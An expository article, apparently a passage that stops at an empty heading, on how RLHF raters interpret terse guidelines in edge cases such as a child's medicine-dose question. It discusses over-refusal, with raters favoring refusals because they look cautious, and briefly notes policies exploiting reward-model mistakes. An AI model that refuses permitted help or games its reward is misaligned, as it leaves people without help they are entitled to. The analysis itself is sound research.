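# How human raters apply terse labeling guidelines to edge cases, and what models learn from the results

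## From labeling guideline to trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model toward outputs that people judge to be good. Developers turned to it because nobody can write a formula for a helpful or harmless answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. Companies pay raters, also called annotators or labelers, to make these choices using written instructions called the guideline.

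A terse guideline tells raters what to reward or penalize, but not what the rule protects or what its authors hope to achieve with it. That can be enough for the cases the authors had in mind. In edge cases, which the rule's wording does not clearly settle or its authors did not foresee, raters have to guess, and their guesses enter the training data in the same form as every other label.

### How a judgment becomes a score

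OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 descendant of its GPT-3 language model, illustrates the whole pipeline. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote example answers, which the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. Every ranking yields preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. Four ranked responses yield six pairs, and nine yield 36.

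The pairs train a reward model, which is a language model altered to take in a prompt and a response and output one number, the reward. It learns only from which response won, without access to the guideline or the rater's reasons.

To turn wins into numbers, developers use a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. In words, the probability that response A beats response B is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards. In symbols, with $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the two rewards:

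$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A and B have equal rewards, A has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises that to 73%, a lead of 2 raises it to 88%, and a deficit of 2 lowers it to 12%. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding ten points to every reward would not change the predictions. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues used the same formula to train Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue model, in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). They also call it an Elo model, after the chess rating system based on the same idea.

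Training adjusts the reward model to fit its predictions to the raters' choices as closely as possible. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the model scored the chosen response 2 points higher than the other, the penalty is about 0.13. If it scored the chosen response 2 points lower, the penalty is about 2.13, and the correction is much larger.

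The last stage trains the policy, the model that users will talk to. The policy responds to a new set of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores the responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to produce responses that score higher. Ouyang and colleagues also penalized the policy for moving far from the model it started as, because a policy that optimizes the score too hard starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Developers can then send the new policy's outputs to raters and repeat the process.

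Some of the information raters provide is lost before training. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic let raters mark the strength of a preference, then discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. Sparrow's raters judged rule-following on a five-step scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow", but Glaese and colleagues discarded the "unsure" ratings and reduced the rest to yes or no. A rater who chose "probably" on an edge case therefore produced the same label as one who was certain.

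### Three guidelines from 2022

Anthropic's guidelines were among the least specific. Bai and colleagues, who wanted to test a training method rather than define "helpful" and "harmless", "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit." The workers chatted with a model, saw two responses at each turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful response. About 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the early data. The researchers kept workers on for the sophistication and variety of their conversations and did not screen them for agreement with anyone. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) classes this as an evidence model of annotation, in which the developer picks people who think well about complex questions and treats their judgments as information about the answer. The paper contrasts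 Anthropic with OpenAI, which did screen raters for agreement.

The workers did get some guidance. A pop-up gave basic instructions, and a linked page explained the verdicts on sample responses. In one example, about introducing a new dog to the family cat, the page marks down a confident answer because it is wrong and cites made-up statistics. The researchers also ran a Slack channel where they "discussed difficult edge cases with the group as they came up." "Raters used their own intuitions" is a fair summary of the policy, but the raters also received a good deal of informal guidance.

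DeepMind broke good conduct for its chatbot, Sparrow, down into 23 rules. Raters saw one rule at a time, tried to talk Sparrow into breaking it, and then judged whether it had. Glaese and colleagues kept the rules "short and standalone" so that raters could understand each one quickly without other context. A typical rule is "Do not make statements which are threatening". The medical rule, one of the longest, begins "Do not give an impression of medical authority or expertise". It also forbids medical advice, recommends suggesting a doctor, and allows general questions about biology and medicine. An in-house legal expert helped with the wording.

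The Sparrow rules mostly don't include reasons, though an appendix to the paper records where they came from. The rules against claiming a body or feelings, for instance, rest on a worry that users will rely too much on a system that seems human. Raters could learn about the authors' thinking from a tutorial of five to ten practice tasks, each followed by the correct answer and an explanation. Unlike the usual pipeline, Sparrow's also had a second kind of reward model alongside its preference models. This model received the conversation and the text of a rule, but not the rationale for the rule, and estimated whether Sparrow had followed it.

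OpenAI published its InstructGPT instructions through a link, and an appendix to the paper prints a page-long excerpt. The excerpt defines helpful, truthful and harmless, with examples under each (a helpful answer shouldn't assume that "football" means American football). For most tasks, truthfulness and harmlessness matter more than helpfulness. A rater may reverse that order only if one output is much more helpful, is only slightly less truthful or harmless, and does not belong to a high-stakes domain such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, raters should ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. That question is the closest any of the three guidelines comes to a rationale, since a rater can reason from it when the rules don't cover a case. It also leaves raters a lot of discretion, and the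 excerpt ends by instructing them to "use your best judgment".

OpenAI wrote these instructions for the final evaluations, so they may not explain InstructGPT's behavior. While collecting training labels, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. The instructions also changed during the project, partly because the researchers found some of them confusing or inconsistent.

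### What is known of practice in 2025 and 2026

Those documents are four years old, and guidelines have grown since. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) puts Anthropic's data in a first generation of general preference datasets. It describes later collection methods that used fuller guidelines and more examples, a training course, trial assignments that raters had to pass before joining, and manual checks afterwards.

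Commercial practice seems to have moved in the same direction. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert writes that a developer buying labels from a vendor first agrees with the vendor on intricate documents full of details, corner cases and priorities. A smaller contract might cost around $500,000 and run for six weeks, and the first weeks go largely to calibration. Many newer teams use AI feedback instead of any human data. This feedback can come from AI graders, which are language models that judge outputs by a written rule. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data used for the latest models is unknown.

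Even a long guideline can be terse in the sense that matters here, since it can list a hundred corner cases and explain none of them. Outsiders usually cannot check whether a guideline explains its cases, because developers rarely publish what their raters read. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 disclosure items. One item covers the instructions a developer gives for its largest sources of human-generated data. It is one of twelve items on data acquisition, on which the average score was 31%. IBM met all twelve. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI met none, so they did not disclose their instructions. OpenAI met only one for its o3 model, although it had published its evaluation instructions for InstructGPT. The group scores do not show which of the companies in between disclosed their instructions.

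Academic papers often omit their labeling guidelines too. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 language-research papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers released the guidelines for 34.1% of the tasks and reported rater training for 18.7%. The rates across the whole field may be lower, since the search favored papers that mention human annotation prominently.

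Outsiders can study only old guidelines and academic ones. The long documents behind current commercial models are private, so outsiders can't tell whether they include reasons for their rules.

### Measuring agreement

If raters guess differently, they will disagree, and researchers need a way to say by how much. The simplest measure is the percentage of items to which two raters give the same label. It misleads when one label is rare, as "this breaks the rule" often is, because two raters who flagged items at random would still agree on most of them. Kappa corrects for this:

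$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

A kappa of 1 means that the raters always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more often than chance would produce.

If two raters each flag 10 of 100 items, they would both flag an item 1% of the time by chance (0.1 × 0.1) and both pass it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so chance agreement is 82%. If they agree on 86 items, kappa is only (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. Kappa is low because 83 of the 86 agreements are on items neither rater flagged. They both flagged only 3 items, and each flagged 7 that the other passed.

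The same 86% can also be a good result. If the two responses in a preference pair are equally likely to win, chance agreement is 50%, and 86% observed agreement gives a kappa of 0.72. Percentage agreement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common each label was. When Kunilovskaya and colleagues checked their own coding of papers, several categories had high percentage agreement but a low Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure. They attributed the mismatch to skewed labels.

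### One rule with two purposes

Suppose a guideline contains the rule "Do not give medical advice", which is similar to Sparrow's, and doesn't elaborate on it. A parent asks the model what the dose chart on a medicine's label says for a child who weighs 14 kg. The rater has to choose the better of two responses, one that quotes the correct row of the chart and one that declines and suggests asking a pharmacist.

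Whether quoting the chart breaks the rule depends on the rule's purpose. It may be meant to prevent wrong doses, chosen for an individual by a system that cannot examine anyone. In that case quoting the chart may be a breach, because the parent will measure out whatever amount the response gives for this child, and a model that quotes charts will eventually quote the wrong row. But if the rule is meant to stop the model from posing as a doctor, quoting is fine, because anyone can read a printed label aloud without claiming expertise.

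In ordinary cases, the two purposes lead to the same label. If a user describes chest pains and asks which drug to take, the model should not name one under either purpose. If a user asks how vaccines work, the model may explain under both. A rater could label thousands of such items correctly without learning which purpose the authors had in mind, and a supervisor checking the labels could not tell which purpose the rater had assumed.

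The real guidelines do not fully settle the case either. Sparrow's ban on giving an impression of medical authority fits the second purpose, but its ban on medical advice could serve either one, and the exception for general questions hardly covers a dose for one particular child. The InstructGPT instructions list medical advice as high-stakes, so a rater is not allowed to trade a little safety for a lot of helpfulness. The rater must still decide whether accurately quoting a label is unsafe at all, and the question about the customer assistant probably favors quoting it. Anthropic's longer instructions called for extra humility on sensitive questions and encouragement to seek expert advice. Under those instructions, the best response would quote the chart and also tell the parent to check with a pharmacist, but neither of the two responses the rater can choose from does both.

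## What raters do when a rule does not settle the case

A rater comparing the dose-chart pair usually has to pick one of the two responses to finish the task. The rater can get from "Do not give medical advice" to a choice in at least six ways, and these ways do not all lead to the same response.

### Six ways to choose

One approach is to take the words literally. Under a rule against medical advice, a rater might prefer the response that declines to give a dose, because a dose of medicine is plainly a medical matter. An equally literal rater might focus on the word "advice" and prefer the response that quotes the dosage chart, because it answers the question and reading out a printed number recommends nothing. Literal reading settles a case only if the words have one ordinary meaning.

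A rater can also infer the rule's purpose, which might be either to prevent wrong doses (which favors declining) or to keep the model from posing as a doctor (which favors quoting). The rater is likely to settle on whichever purpose comes to mind first. A former nurse may think of dosing errors, and someone who has used a lot of chatbots that sound pompous may think of false authority.

Other raters think about who will check the label. If a reviewer corrected a colleague last week for approving a response that named a drug, the prudent choice is not to approve a similar one, regardless of the rule's purpose.

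Raters' personal values can also decide the label. A parent who has sat up at night with a feverish child when every pharmacy was closed may find the refusal useless and a little unkind. Another rater may feel that no chatbot should discuss a child's medicine.

Many raters who are unsure choose whatever looks safer, which here means declining. They can easily picture the harm that quoting a dose could cause, because the number is in the response, but they don't see the harm from declining, such as when a parent gives up and guesses the dose.

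Finally, a rater may judge by visible features such as length, tone or formatting instead of the rule. The rater may prefer a refusal in three warm sentences to a bare number, or a tidy quotation from the chart to a curt refusal.

A label in favor of declining could come from any of the six strategies, and the label doesn't record which. Evidence on how people choose is uneven. Good experiments exist on wording and purpose, but their participants were volunteers rather than raters. Evidence on the other strategies comes mostly from fieldwork and journalism.

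### Wording against purpose

The experiments grew out of a debate in legal philosophy. In 1958, H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller argued in the *Harvard Law Review* over an imaginary rule that forbids vehicles in a park. Hart held that such a rule has a core of settled meaning. People can argue about roller skates, but the rule clearly covers an ordinary car, and nobody needs to consider the rule's purpose to see that. Fuller replied with the example of a working Second World War truck that some locals want to mount on a pedestal as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but he thought the rule obviously didn't cover it, and that people could see this only by considering the rule's purpose.

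Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, derived predictions about ordinary people from the debate. In their second study, 200 volunteers judged stories about four rules, including bans on vehicles in a park and on cellphones in class. In each story, someone violated the rule's wording, its purpose, both or neither. The researchers illustrate the design with a ban on shoes in a house, meant to keep the floor clean.

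| What the person broke | Illustration | Judged a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and purpose | Dirty boots | 93% |
| Wording only | Brand-new shoes | 62% |
| Purpose only | Muddy bare feet | 22% |
| Neither | Clean bare feet | 4% |

Wording counted for more than purpose, but both mattered. The 98 participants with legal training showed the same pattern.

If these people had been raters, their labels would have been unreliable when a rule's wording and purpose conflicted. If every story that broke only the wording split people 62 to 38, two raters picked at random would agree 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from coin flips. They would agree 87% of the time on stories that broke both the wording and the purpose.

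An earlier study in the same paper also shows people relying on something besides a rule's wording and stated purpose. Struchiner and colleagues told 272 volunteers about a restaurant that had banned dogs to avoid bothering its customers. Nearly everyone (96%) said that a misbehaved dog broke the rule, and 7% said that a goldfish did. For a silent dog that sat in its owner's purse and looked like a teddy bear, the figure was 90%, but for a guide dog it was only 48%. Both are dogs, and the volunteers thought that both would bother customers very little, so something else must explain the difference of 42 percentage points. Presumably people know that guide dogs are usually exempt from such bans, or they think it wrong to turn away a blind customer. Raters with the same background knowledge would probably split in the same way, with about half making an exception that the guideline doesn't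 state.

In the last of the four studies, asking a separate question about blame also changed how people judged rule-breaking. The 364 participants rated on a seven-point scale whether someone had broken a rule. Those who were not asked about blame gave wording-only and purpose-only cases almost the same average rating, 3.46 and 3.54. Among those who also rated whether the person deserved moral blame, the averages were 4.58 for wording-only cases and 3.45 for purpose-only cases. Struchiner and colleagues suggest that the separate question lets people keep their moral view out of the verdict on the rule. The researchers can't tell whether purpose is part of what people mean by a rule, or whether people bend the verdict to excuse someone who did nothing wrong.

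Both explanations have the same practical consequence for labeling. A rater who can only choose the better response has to combine the rule, the likely harm and sympathy for the parent in that one choice. If the rater could say separately whether the response was harmful, they would probably apply the rule more literally. This prediction extrapolates from volunteers' judgments of people in stories.

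Speed also affects how much weight people give to a rule's wording and its purpose. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, report results from a 2023 experiment by Flanagan and others, in which people judged similar stories either within 4 seconds or after a compulsory 15-second wait. Breaking the wording raised the chance of a "violation" verdict by about 48 percentage points in the fast group and 66 in the slow group. Breaking the purpose raised it by about 39 points in the fast group and 24 in the slow group. The slow group also had to justify their answers in a short paragraph, so the wait may not explain all of the difference. It is easier to defend a verdict by citing a rule's wording than its purpose, and raters who must write explanations may also favor the wording for this reason.

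Unlike raters working from a terse guideline, the participants in all these experiments knew the rule's purpose. The restaurant owner's reason, for example, was part of the story. The experiments therefore measure how people weigh a purpose they know, whereas a rater with the dose chart has to invent one first. If raters invent different purposes, they may disagree more than the volunteers did. If they instead ignore purpose and follow the wording, they could disagree less. The experiments don't show which is more common.

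### Matching other raters

*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen et al., 2022) extended this work to 15 countries, with 5,794 participants across all its studies. People mostly went by a rule's letter rather than its spirit, but how strongly they did so varied markedly between countries, because moral judgments affected verdicts more in some than in others. Legal experts were more literal than laypeople. This gives some reason to expect that the same guideline will produce different labels if a vendor moves the work to another country.

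They also tested why people might come to favor literal readings. Participants in a two-player game had an incentive to give the same verdict as their partner but could not communicate. The incentive made them follow the literal meaning more closely. Hannikainen et al. describe literal meaning as a focal point, an option people can converge on because each expects the others to notice it. I know that my partner and I have both read the word "dogs", even if I don't know whether my partner sympathizes with the blind customer.

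Raters whose pay or standing depends on agreement are in a similar position. If they label alone, they should drift toward literal readings, even when most of them privately think those readings are silly. This is an inference from the game, since Hannikainen et al. did not study raters.

The inference weakens in two situations. The first is when the wording offers no focal point, as with the dose chart, which a literal reading of "medical advice" could include or exclude. Raters would then need something else to converge on, and a refusal is an obvious candidate because everyone knows that it looks cautious. The second is when raters can talk to one another, unlike the players in the game, because they can then agree on any convention, literal or not.

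### Guesswork on the job

Raters do talk, often about what somebody else wants. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks at two companies that label images, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. They conducted 24 interviews with annotators, managers and engineers, some of whom worked at other firms.

In Sofia, a team marked damage on photographs of cars for a Spanish client. They chose the damaged part, outlined the damage, and classified its type and severity. The founder believed the client was building an app for insurance claims, though she was vague about it. Ali briefed the other annotators, answered their questions and reviewed their work, but he didn't know what the labels were for. He told the researchers that he didn't ask, and that a client's instructions normally provided "all we need".

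The client had sent step-by-step instructions with example pictures, but annotators could still disagree about where a scratch ended or how bad it was. When their labels differed, the company brought them in for what the founder called "alignment meetings". These meetings can make labels consistent without making them right. If Ali didn't know why the client wanted the outlines, he could teach everyone to draw them his way, but he couldn't use the client's purpose to work out how to label a kind of damage the instructions left out.

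By contrast, a large potential client asked the Buenos Aires team to count and classify the vehicles in footage of a gas station, but left the categories to them. The client had also given the job to competing firms and planned to hire the best. The team started with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then added pickups, SUVs and semi-trucks as they appeared. They were unsure whether an SUV was a car and whether an ambulance needed its own category. Several people worried about not knowing exactly what the client expected. "We are not really used to this kind of ambiguity," said one reviewer. The team could not work out the right categories from the footage, because they depended on what the client meant to do with the counts.

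For *AI Is a Lot of Work* (2023), the journalist Josh Dzieza signed up with Remotasks, a platform run by the data vendor Scale AI, and took a course on labeling clothes in social-media photos. The instructions repeated, in several colors, the rule to label real items that real people can wear. The test then included a picture of a magazine with photos of women in dresses. He reasoned that nobody can wear a photograph and left the dresses unlabeled, but they counted as real. Reflections of clothes in a mirror did too.

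The reason was that an image model works from pixels, and a reflected shirt can look just like a real one. Labeling shirts but not their reflections therefore gives the model contradictory examples. A rater who knew this could have worked out both answers, but Dzieza had only the wording. He read it literally, which was sensible but wrong, and learned the answers by trial and error.

Once Dzieza reached the paid work, the instructions filled 43 printed pages. Raters had to label leggings but not tights, shoes but not flippers, and costumes but not armor. In an interview for Marketplace's *Teaching AI to think like a human*, he said such manuals grow when raters run into a case that nobody expected, such as a folded shirt or chain mail, and somebody adds an instruction. A former Scale employee told him that the rules start out fairly simple, then the first thousand images come back and the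 engineers start to argue. Each addition settles one item, but a rater who learns that costumes count and armor doesn't still won't know whether to label a fencing jacket.

Victor, a Remotasks worker in Kenya, told other raters about good tasks in WhatsApp groups and held video calls to show them how to do the work. When Dzieza struggled with a task about labeling traffic-control directors, unsure whether they counted while eating lunch on the sidewalk, Victor told him that everyone knew to avoid it because it was tricky and badly paid. If experienced raters avoid ambiguous tasks, the hardest edge cases may go to the least experienced.

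Chatbot raters do a different task from image labelers but have described similar problems. Anna, a worker in Texas who rated Sparrow, had to weigh accuracy, helpfulness and harmlessness while checking that the model wasn't giving medical advice. She often had to choose between two bad responses and explain her choice in writing. Another worker, on a different platform, rated a chatbot by whatever criteria she wanted and told Dzieza that she hadn't figured out what the developers were trying to do.

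*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media report based on leaked documents, describes how hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT prompts, summarize what they think the user wants, then rate and critique several responses. One guide asks for a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm." Other documents show contractors training the model to be less sycophantic and not to present itself as human. Being warm and avoiding sycophancy can conflict. When a user shares a mediocre poem, one rater might find a compliment appropriately warm while another calls it flattery. Unless another part of the guide specifies how much warmth is appropriate, the rater has to decide.

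The second step, summarizing the user's intent, makes the rater settle on an interpretation of the prompt before judging the responses. In the dose-chart case, the summaries could show that raters disagree about whether the parent wants a number read aloud or wants to know how much to give. They would not show what each rater thought the medical rule was for. OpenAI's contractors can sometimes avoid guessing, because they have a guide with instructions to escalate tasks with potential safety concerns. But a rater who isn't sure whether the dose chart is a safety concern would still have to guess whether to escalate it.

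### Which guess pays

Raters guess under pressure from the people who check and pay them. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 interviews. The median wage was $15 an hour. More than half of the workers who received an estimated time for each task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of all respondents regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The organizations also list unclear evaluation metrics as one way workers lack control over their work. Both organizations campaign on these issues and the sample is small, so the percentages may not hold for all US raters. But the complaints match what workers elsewhere told Dzieza, who writes that a wrong guess on Remotasks could get someone banned from a task.

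The effect of such pressure depends on how the company checks the work. Some companies mix in hidden test questions whose answers they have already fixed, and others compare raters with one another. Suppose a rater is 70% sure that the people who wrote the guideline would want the model to quote the dose chart, but expects 60% of other raters to be cautious and prefer the refusal. If the item is a hidden test written by those same people, choosing the quote has a 70% chance of passing, so the rater should choose it. If the company scores agreement with another rater picked at random, choosing the quote matches 40% of the time and choosing the refusal matches 60%, so the rater should choose the refusal.

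If every rater reasons this way, nearly all will choose the refusal, and the company will see high agreement on an answer that most of its raters think is wrong. The company cannot tell from an agreement score whether raters share an understanding of the rule or an expectation about what other people will click.

Hidden tests avoid that trap, but only for cases the test writers have thought about. Test items need a defensible answer, so they tend to be ordinary cases, which a rater can pass with either idea of what the medical rule is for. When a test includes an edge case, the rater may learn the answer without the reason, as Dzieza did. He could conclude that photos of dresses count, but the same manual excluded a cartoon shoe with eyeballs, which left it unclear whether a realistic painting of a dress would count. Because raters can't tell which items are tests, they also have a reason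 to think about the auditor on every item.

Time limits and piece rates discourage careful thought. Suppose a two-minute answer to an edge case passes review 70% of the time and a six-minute answer passes 80% of the time. In an hour, a quick rater finishes 30 tasks, of which 21 pass, while a careful one finishes 10, of which 8 pass. If only passed tasks earn money, the careful rater earns less than half as much. But if failed tasks can lead to a ban, speed carries a risk, because the quick rater fails 9 tasks an hour and the careful one fails 2. A rater worried about a ban might slow down, or might avoid the task, as Victor advised.

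Raters also risk suspicion if they work too fast. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that some OpenAI contractors review the work of others and treat very quick completion as one sign that a person has used AI. These reviewers have written instructions not to tell people why they are under suspicion. One contractor, who had trained models for various companies, told Cox that they either chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst. On an edge case, a single label chosen out of sabotage or indifference can look exactly like an honest guess.

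None of this field evidence measures how much a given pay or auditing scheme changes the labels. The survey and the journalism show that the pressures exist, and the coordination game experimentally supports one of their likely effects. The effects of hidden tests and time limits are inferred only from the incentives they create. The speed experiment doesn't supply the missing evidence, because raters usually have far more than four seconds and its participants knew the purpose they relied on when hurried.

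### Can wording settle a label?

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) draws on hermeneutics, the philosophy of interpretation, to argue that better wording can never remove the need for judgment. Someone has to decide which features of a case matter, how broadly to read the rule, and what to do when it conflicts with another. Adding more rules doesn't remove that need, because someone has to interpret those too. On this view, raters do a little interpretation every time they label a preference.

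Even the people who write the rules disagree about how to apply them. Dzieza reports that four DeepMind researchers, taking a turn at labeling, ended up debating whether Sparrow had assumed the gender of a user who wanted relationship advice, though they had access to the reasons behind the rules. Geoffrey Irving, a DeepMind researcher, told him that the company held weekly meetings to rerate data and discuss ambiguous cases, sometimes with outside experts. Not knowing a rule's purpose therefore can't be the only source of disagreement. A later section takes up whether stating the purpose helps.

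But the experiments fit badly with the strong version of the view, that wording never settles anything by itself. Ninety percent of volunteers thought that the silent dog in the purse broke the ban on dogs, although they knew the ban's purpose and thought the dog would bother hardly anyone. Struchiner and colleagues conclude that their results conflict with the claim that nobody can apply a rule without considering its purpose. For another study, they wrote 24 stories meant to be borderline, and about ten people judged each. Yet everyone who judged the story about a 60 km/h speed limit gave the highest possible rating for breaking the rule.

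Razeghi could answer that these people were also interpreting and happened to interpret alike. That may be true, but it matters little to a company buying labels, which needs to know whether raters will agree. Annotators also sometimes disagree when all the relevant principles favor the same response. Razeghi describes these cases as misreading or ignoring the text, which partly concedes the point, because a rater can only misread a rule if it has a right reading in that case.

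Raters can also agree on a reading that the guideline writers didn't intend, which is a more serious limit on wording. "Label real items that real people can wear" seemed clear enough to Dzieza, and other newcomers might well have agreed with him that a photograph of a dress isn't a dress, in which case they would all have produced the same wrong labels. Plain wording makes labels predictable, but whether those labels meet the developer's needs depends on how well the guideline writers foresaw the cases.

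More specific wording could settle the dose chart case. If the medical rule said "Do not state a dose for a particular patient, even when quoting a label", raters could apply it without working out what the rule is meant to protect. But they would have to guess again if a parent asked which row of the chart covers a child who weighs 14 kg and the model answered "the second one". That response states no dose, yet it tells the parent exactly how much to give.

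## How much raters disagree, and how much of it the rules leave open

Disagreement between raters can be a sign that they are guessing. Researchers have measured plenty of disagreement, but it is much harder to tell how much of it comes from the guideline.

### Agreement in RLHF projects

The best-known figures date from 2022. OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). A second group, whom OpenAI hired without its screening test and whose labels it did not train on, agreed 77.3% of the time. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that crowdworkers agreed with researchers about 63% of the time, which they called poor. Glaese and colleagues reported that Sparrow's raters agreed with one another on the best response 67% of the time.

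These percentages have different chance baselines. Sparrow's raters chose among three responses, so random guesses would have matched about a third of the time, compared with half for raters choosing between two. Sparrow's Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was 0.44. If both responses in a pair are equally likely to win and ties aren't allowed, InstructGPT's 72.6% converts to an alpha of about 0.45, so Sparrow's and InstructGPT's raters were probably about equally consistent. Under the same assumptions, Anthropic's 63% converts to 0.26.

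Later projects have not clearly achieved higher agreement. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall preference agreed 61.65% of the time. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants support human agency, 468 crowdworkers rated 900 responses, and the average alpha between one rater and the mean of the others was 0.32. When the researchers reviewed disagreements between the crowdworkers and an AI grader, they tended to side with the grader and suspected that the crowdworkers had lacked knowledge or time.

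Labels can be useful even when raters often disagree about them. Glaese and colleagues point out that earlier projects had improved their models with such labels. Scattered mistakes can cancel out when raters judge thousands of similar cases, but a particular kind of edge case may have only a handful of labels, so mistakes there have less chance to cancel.

Because edge cases are rare, they also barely affect the overall figure. Suppose 5% of items are edge cases on which raters agree half the time, as they would by flipping coins, and raters agree on 74% of the rest. Overall agreement is then 72.8%. If a better guideline raised agreement on the edge cases to 74% too, the overall figure would rise by only 1.2 points. That is less than the margin of error on InstructGPT's figure, so a developer who watched only overall agreement could miss the improvement.

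*RE for AI in Practice* (2025) reports interviews with people who work on data labeling for self-driving cars, one of whom said that guidelines cannot be very concise and also cover every scenario. In the Sparrow study, Glaese and colleagues asked raters to provoke harmful statements of any kind. At least 19 of 566 dialogues (3.4%) contained harms that none of the specific rules covered, all involving hazardous information or misinformation. The raters were trying to cause trouble, so the rate in ordinary use could be quite different. This rough count also leaves out cases like the dose chart, where a rule exists but its wording doesn't settle the answer.

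### Why raters disagree

Suppose two raters give opposite labels to the dose-chart pair. One of them may have clicked the wrong button, or they may have different values. They may have imagined different situations, because the parent didn't say whether the child had already taken a dose. Or they may have interpreted the guideline differently, because it doesn't specify whether reading a chart aloud counts as advice.

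Each cause calls for a different remedy, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that the datasets available for analysis typically contain only the prompt, the responses and the choice. If a dataset also shows who gave each label, researchers can at least check whether raters contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes treating such inconsistency as a sign that a recorded preference may not be valid.

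Raters can make mistakes without being careless. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) had students label the opinions in German restaurant reviews, using written guidelines and an instructional video. Students were supposed to leave a category blank if the sentence expressed no opinion about it, but two of them systematically marked such categories "neutral", an error that a check for self-contradiction would not have detected.

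One undefined word can leave a gap in a guideline. An interviewee in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) recalled a guideline about "relevant" pedestrians that never strictly defined the term, and annotators interpreted it differently. Another interviewee complained about having to read 140 pages to understand the guidelines, and defining every such word would add to the reading.

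In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) divide disagreement into noise and signal. They recommend removing noise, which comes from errors and unclear guidelines, and keeping signal, which comes from tasks where people have to draw on their own beliefs, such as identifying sexist language. They warn against using rigid definitions to raise agreement. In one study they describe, researchers classifying violence on television achieved high agreement with a scheme that put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

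That division works less well when the guideline leaves a value judgment open. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to infer raters' reasons from their labels. They used DICES, a dataset of 350 conversations in which users try to provoke a chatbot, each labeled by the same 123 people. A language model recorded features of the conversations, such as whether the chatbot asked a follow-up question. The researchers then fitted a short set of rules to each rater, predicting which combinations of features led that rater to choose "unsafe", and compared these rules with ones fitted to safety experts' labels.

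Some raters misunderstood the task and marked a conversation unsafe when the user said something harmful, although they were supposed to judge only the chatbot's response. Others disagreed with the experts about edge cases. They marked a conversation unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts considered those responses safe, but Oesterling and colleagues concede that the policy didn't clearly say so.

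In another conversation, the chatbot recommended tea for a cough, which could pass for medical advice. College-educated raters labeled the response unsafe, while raters with a high school education or less labeled it safe. They may have had different values, but a rule on whether home remedies count as medical advice might have settled the label without changing anyone's views. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between differing values and unclear rules is blurry, because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values.

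Their evidence about people's reasons is also indirect. They tested the method by editing texts and checking whether the annotator's verdict changed as predicted, but the annotators were language models. For human raters, the fitted rules show which features go with an "unsafe" label, but a rater may have chosen that label for another reason.

A missing rationale further complicates the division. If the people who wrote the guideline had a purpose in mind but left it out, they can add a sentence stating it, and nobody needs to debate values. If they never agreed on a purpose, raters may be reproducing that disagreement.

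Two experiments give a rough idea of how much the instructions matter. In *Safe RLHF*, agreement rose from 61.65% to 69.00% when crowdworkers judged helpfulness separately and to 66.53% when they judged safety separately. Some of the original disagreement was therefore probably about how to weigh helpfulness against safety, although the separate questions were also simpler. Using the same dialogues for both measurements, Glaese and colleagues found an alpha of 0.37 for whether Sparrow had broken a single general rule against harmful statements and 0.53 for whether it had broken any of their specific rules. An alpha of 0.53 still reflects a lot of disagreement, and agreement was low on some of the subtler specific rules, such as the one against microaggressions.

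Many of the Sparrow raters who chose the best response had never done the rule-rating task, so some may not have known the rules at all. Glaese and colleagues suspect that these raters unknowingly picked responses that broke rules.

### What divided pairs have in common

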